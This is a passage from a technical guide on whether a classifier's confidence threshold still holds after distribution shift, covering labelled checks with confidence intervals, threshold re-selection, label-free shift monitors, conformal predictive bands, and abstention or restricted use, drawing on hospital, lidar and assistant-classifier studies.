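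Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, found this pattern in networks that detect cars from laser scans of the road. They chose a threshold in clear weather to keep the average share of wrong detections among those accepted in each scan below 10%. In one comparison, this average was 9% in clear weather and 17% in rain, although the AUROC was slightly higher in rain (0.856 against 0.844). Wrong detections were more common in rain and were distributed differently across the scans.

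A threshold can also fail because the scores shift overall. Patel and Jung transferred a threshold between two separately trained detectors, each with its own dataset. The AUROC was higher for the second detector (0.905, compared with 0.749 for the first), but its scores were lower overall, so the threshold accepted about 25% of its wrong detections, compared with 8% for the first. Choosing a new threshold can correct a change of scale like this one, but it cannot restore the old performance if right and wrong predictions have become harder to separate.

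### Checking the threshold with labelled cases

For this check, the developer needs a random sample of accepted cases from the new place. The model, score and threshold stay fixed, and experts label the cases without seeing the predictions. In the example above, the threshold accepts 77.5% of patients at the second hospital, so the developer would need about 129 patients to get 100 accepted cases.

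Suppose the experts find 12 errors in 100 accepted cases. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate is about 7% to 20% by Wilson's approximation. The exact Clopper–Pearson method, which Rabanser and Papernot recommend for setting conservative thresholds, gives 6.4% to 20.0%. Both intervals lie above 5%, so the system has not met the promised 5% limit. If the true rate were 5%, a sample of 100 would contain 12 or more errors only 0.4% of the time.

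Under Patel and Jung's rule, the limit holds if the whole interval is at or below it, fails if the whole interval is above it, and is undetermined otherwise. The next table applies this rule to a limit of 5%, using exact intervals.

| Labelled accepted cases | Errors | 95% interval | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0% to 31% | Undetermined |
| 10 | 1 | 0.3% to 45% | Undetermined |
| 100 | 0 | 0% to 3.6% | Holds |
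| 100 | 3 | 0.6% to 8.5% | Undetermined |
| 100 | 12 | 6.4% to 20.0% | Fails |
| 300 | 6 | 0.7% to 4.3% | Holds |

Ten labeled predictions are too few to show that the error rate is within the limit, even if all ten are correct. They can show that the rate is above the limit only if at least three are wrong. If the true error rate is 12%, 11% of samples of ten contain three or more errors, and 28% contain none.

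A developer who only wants to show that the limit holds can use a one-sided 95% bound. With no errors, the smallest sufficient sample is the first whole number at or above

ln(0.05) / ln(1 − limit),

which is 59 for a limit of 5% and 299 for a limit of 1%. For the 5% limit, the sample must contain at least 93 cases if one is wrong and 124 if two are.

These are minimum sizes, and a good classifier can still fail the check by chance. With a true error rate of 2%, a sample of 59 contains no errors only 30% of the time. Priye and colleagues calculate how many labels give an 80% chance of passing. For a limit of 10% and a true error rate of 5%, the hospital needs 179 accepted cases. If it wants a joint guarantee for fifty separate patient groups, each group needs 450, or 13,407 if the true rate is 9%, which is close to the limit.

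Rare diseases require even more labelling. The procedure of Han and colleagues needs at least 42 labelled cases of each class in the earlier two-class example. If 2% of patients have the disease, a hospital would have to label about 2,100 randomly chosen patients to find 42 with it.

The calculations also assume that cases are independent. Ten records from one patient are not independent, and neither are laser scans taken half a second apart, which show nearly the same cars. Patel and Jung had only 9 to 12 rainy recordings in each part of their data. When they counted recordings instead of scans, only 5 of 240 comparisons had a definite outcome, and none of those 5 was a failure, so their result for rain is suggestive but not established.

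### Setting a new threshold

If the old threshold fails, the developer can use labelled cases from the new setting to choose another. The threshold that does best on those cases may have done so by chance. The Learn then Test method avoids favouring such thresholds by fixing the candidates and the order of testing in advance.

1. Start with a strict threshold that still accepts enough labelled cases to pass.
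2. Test whether its error rate is below the limit, for example with the one-sided bound.
3. If it passes, test the next, more lenient threshold.
4. Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed.

Because the procedure stops at the first failure, the chance of choosing a threshold that breaks the limit is at most 5% if each test uses a 95% bound.

Priye and colleagues tried this on a classifier of requests to a virtual assistant, with a limit of 10% errors. In one experiment, they turned a fraction of the confident correct predictions into errors without changing the inputs. At 5%, the error rate among accepted predictions fell to 8.7% with new labels, but the classifier answered only 52% of requests. At 10%, no threshold passed in any run. Stricter thresholds could not help much because the new errors were among the most confident predictions.

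In another experiment, the share of requests that belonged to none of the classifier's classes rose to 30%. With the old threshold, about 25% of accepted predictions were wrong. Reweighting the original labelled cases by the exact change in that share reduced the error rate to 6.5%, and the classifier answered 46% of requests. With estimated weights, it answered 69%, but 13.3% of those answers were wrong, still above the limit.

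Occasional labelling after deployment is a slow way to catch errors. Priye and colleagues simulated a monitor that labelled 5% of requests. When 2.5% of confident correct predictions became errors, the monitor detected the change within 2,000 checks in only 11.3% of runs.

### Tests for shift that need no labels

Tests that need no labels are practical to run on every batch of new cases. Rabanser and Papernot recommend two-sample tests, which check whether old and new inputs could come from the same distribution. These tests miss any change in P(c | f) that leaves the input distribution unchanged, and they also flag harmless changes.

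*Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) shows that a developer can estimate the error at a new place without any labels from it if P(c | f) is the same there as at the original place and some further conditions hold. This works even if the original labels cover only a selected group, such as patients whom doctors chose to test.

Nguyen and colleagues designed their monitor to detect only harmful shifts. It works with TabPFN and TabICL, two models pretrained on millions of artificial tables. These models use a new training set as context, without further training. The monitor makes the model contradict its own predictions on a new batch and raises an alarm if the loss on a fixed set of labelled cases is unusually low. On a familiar batch, the model's predictions are usually confident and correct, so contradicting them makes it harder to get the labelled cases right, and the loss stays higher.

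Nguyen and colleagues tested batches of 128 cases from 14 datasets. They called a shift harmful if it lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points, and seven datasets had harmful shifts. On average across those seven, the monitor raised an alarm for 95% of batches with TabICL and 77% with TabPFN. An alarm based on entropy went off for 96%.

The seven other datasets show how often each alarm is false.

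| Dataset and shift | Change in accuracy (points) | False alarms, TabPFN | False alarms, TabICL | False alarms, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (men to women) | +9.4 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Diabetes Readmission (emergency to planned admissions) | +2.3 | 92% | 100% | 39% |
| Amazon Reviews | −1.5 | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Credit Default (university to graduate school) | −2.8 | 100% | 24% | 39% |
| Folktables (between US states) | −3.1 | 2% | 58% | 50% |
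| Bank Marketing (summer to autumn 2008) | −4.4 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| CelebA (between groups of faces) | −4.5 | 73% | 3% | 61% |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that their monitor best balances detecting harmful shifts and ignoring harmless ones, but its advantage over entropy is fragile. With TabICL, it raised no alarm on 57% of the harmless batches, compared with 42% for entropy, but almost all of this difference comes from the Adult dataset. Without that dataset, both raised no alarm on about half of the harmless batches. The main results also use a learning rate chosen using known shifted data, which a hospital would not have, although a fixed rate performed similarly on average.

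"Harmless" is also a matter of degree. Accuracy fell by 4.4 points on the bank data, which means 44 more errors per thousand cases, and a hospital might well want to know about a drop of that size. The clearest false alarm is on the diabetes data, where accuracy rose.

The monitor raises false alarms because it responds to any change in the inputs, while a shift changes accuracy only if it changes how many cases are of the kinds the classifier gets wrong. Suppose a classifier is always right about patients of kinds A and B and always wrong about kind C. Replacing every A with a B may change most of the inputs, but the error rate stays the same. Nguyen and colleagues propose raising an alarm only if the model's average confidence also drops. This can remove false alarms, but it relies on confidence that may be wrong after the shift.

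The heart disease data, which shifts from patients in Cleveland to patients in Hungary, is the case most like a move between hospitals. Accuracy fell by 15.6 points, yet the monitor gave an alarm for only 71% of batches with either model, compared with 77% for entropy. It is therefore worth labeling a sample even when the monitor gives no alarm.

### Conformal predictive bands

A single predicted probability does not show how much data supports it. *Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts* (Jonkers and Ziegel, 2026) replaces it with a band. For a numerical outcome, such as a patient's length of stay, the band gives a lower and an upper probability that the outcome is at most y, for every y. Under the method's assumptions, at least one calibrated forecast lies inside the band.

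One version groups similar patients and considers every possible outcome for the new patient. Suppose 12 of 19 similar patients left hospital within ten days. If the new patient stays longer, the share becomes 12/20, and if not, 13/20, so the band runs from 0.60 to 0.65. With only four similar patients, three of whom left within ten days, it runs from 0.60 to 0.80. In general, its width is

w_new / (w_new + W),

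where w_new is the new patient's weight and W is the total weight of the similar patients. The weights are those of weighted conformal prediction, so they are higher for patients who are more common in the new data than in the old. If the new patient has five times the weight of each of the 19 others, the band widens to 0.50 to 0.71. The band therefore widens both when the sample is small and when the patient is unlike most of the training data.

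Jonkers and Ziegel usually have to estimate the weights, so they widen the band further to cover a range of plausible weights. They tested three versions of the method on artificial data with covariate shift. The intervals were meant to cover 90% of outcomes, and they covered 83% to 88% without weights, 91% to 94% with estimated weights, and 95% to 97% with the extra widening.

The method's general theorem allows any shift with known weights, but its practical form assumes covariate shift. The old data must also include the kinds of patients who appear in the new data. The range of weights must contain all the true weights at once with the stated confidence, and in the experiments this holds only approximately, for large samples. The developer must choose the groups before calculating the weights.

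Jonkers and Ziegel did not test whether outcomes with wide bands have larger errors, but they suggest doing so in future work. For now, a wide band is better evidence of missing data than of a wrong prediction.

### Collecting data, abstaining or restricting use

Adding more of the same training data helps if accuracy on labelled cases from the place of use still improves as the training set grows. If accuracy has levelled off, the additional data should come from the place of use. In the sepsis study described at the start, a network trained on 10% of the Boston records did better in Boston than one trained on all the Swiss records. The developer should keep some of the new labelled cases out of training and use them to check the threshold afterwards.

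Abstaining makes sense when the score ranks errors well and someone has time for the rejected cases. Even with a fixed threshold, the number of rejected cases can rise unexpectedly. In the example with two hospitals, the same threshold sends 15% of patients to a doctor at the first and 22.5% at the second. Stricter limits on errors can also make a system reject far more cases. Priye and colleagues tested a system for an AI agent's use of software tools. It could act on 79% of requests when up to 20% of its actions were allowed to be wrong, but on only 17% when the limit was 10%. In Patel and Jung's scan-level results, transferred thresholds that met a 1% limit accepted at most 29% of the correct detections.

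Restricting use is better when the failures occur in a group that staff can recognise beforehand, such as children or patients from one ward. The restriction does not depend on the score, so it also protects against errors made with high confidence. Patel and Jung cite ISO/PAS 8800, a standard for AI in road vehicles, which requires developers to identify and report when a system meets its safety requirements for only part of its possible inputs. A hospital can also restrict use for any group that it does not yet have enough labels to check.

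### Failure signs

The same sign can have several causes, so the table gives a check that helps to tell them apart.

| Sign | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Scores stay flat as training data shrink | The ensemble's members are too similar or share a bias | Train models on separate samples and compare their predictions and errors |
| Confidence stays high while errors rise | Inputs lie outside the training range, or P(c \| f) has changed | Compare feature ranges, then label a random sample of the most confident predictions |
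| The classifier abstains on nearly everything | The scores have moved, there are too few labels to pass a threshold, or the old and new inputs hardly overlap | Label some rejected cases, compare the scores of right predictions in both places, and calculate the effective sample size |
| Accepted cases break the error limit, but the AUROC is unchanged | Errors are more common, or all scores have moved | Compare the overall error rates and the typical scores of right predictions |
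| A label-free test gives an alarm, but accuracy is unchanged | The inputs changed where the classifier is usually right | Check the error rate separately for the groups that became more common |
| No alarm, but labelled cases contain more errors | P(c \| f) has changed, or the shift is too small for the test | Label recent cases and compare outcomes for similar patients in both places |
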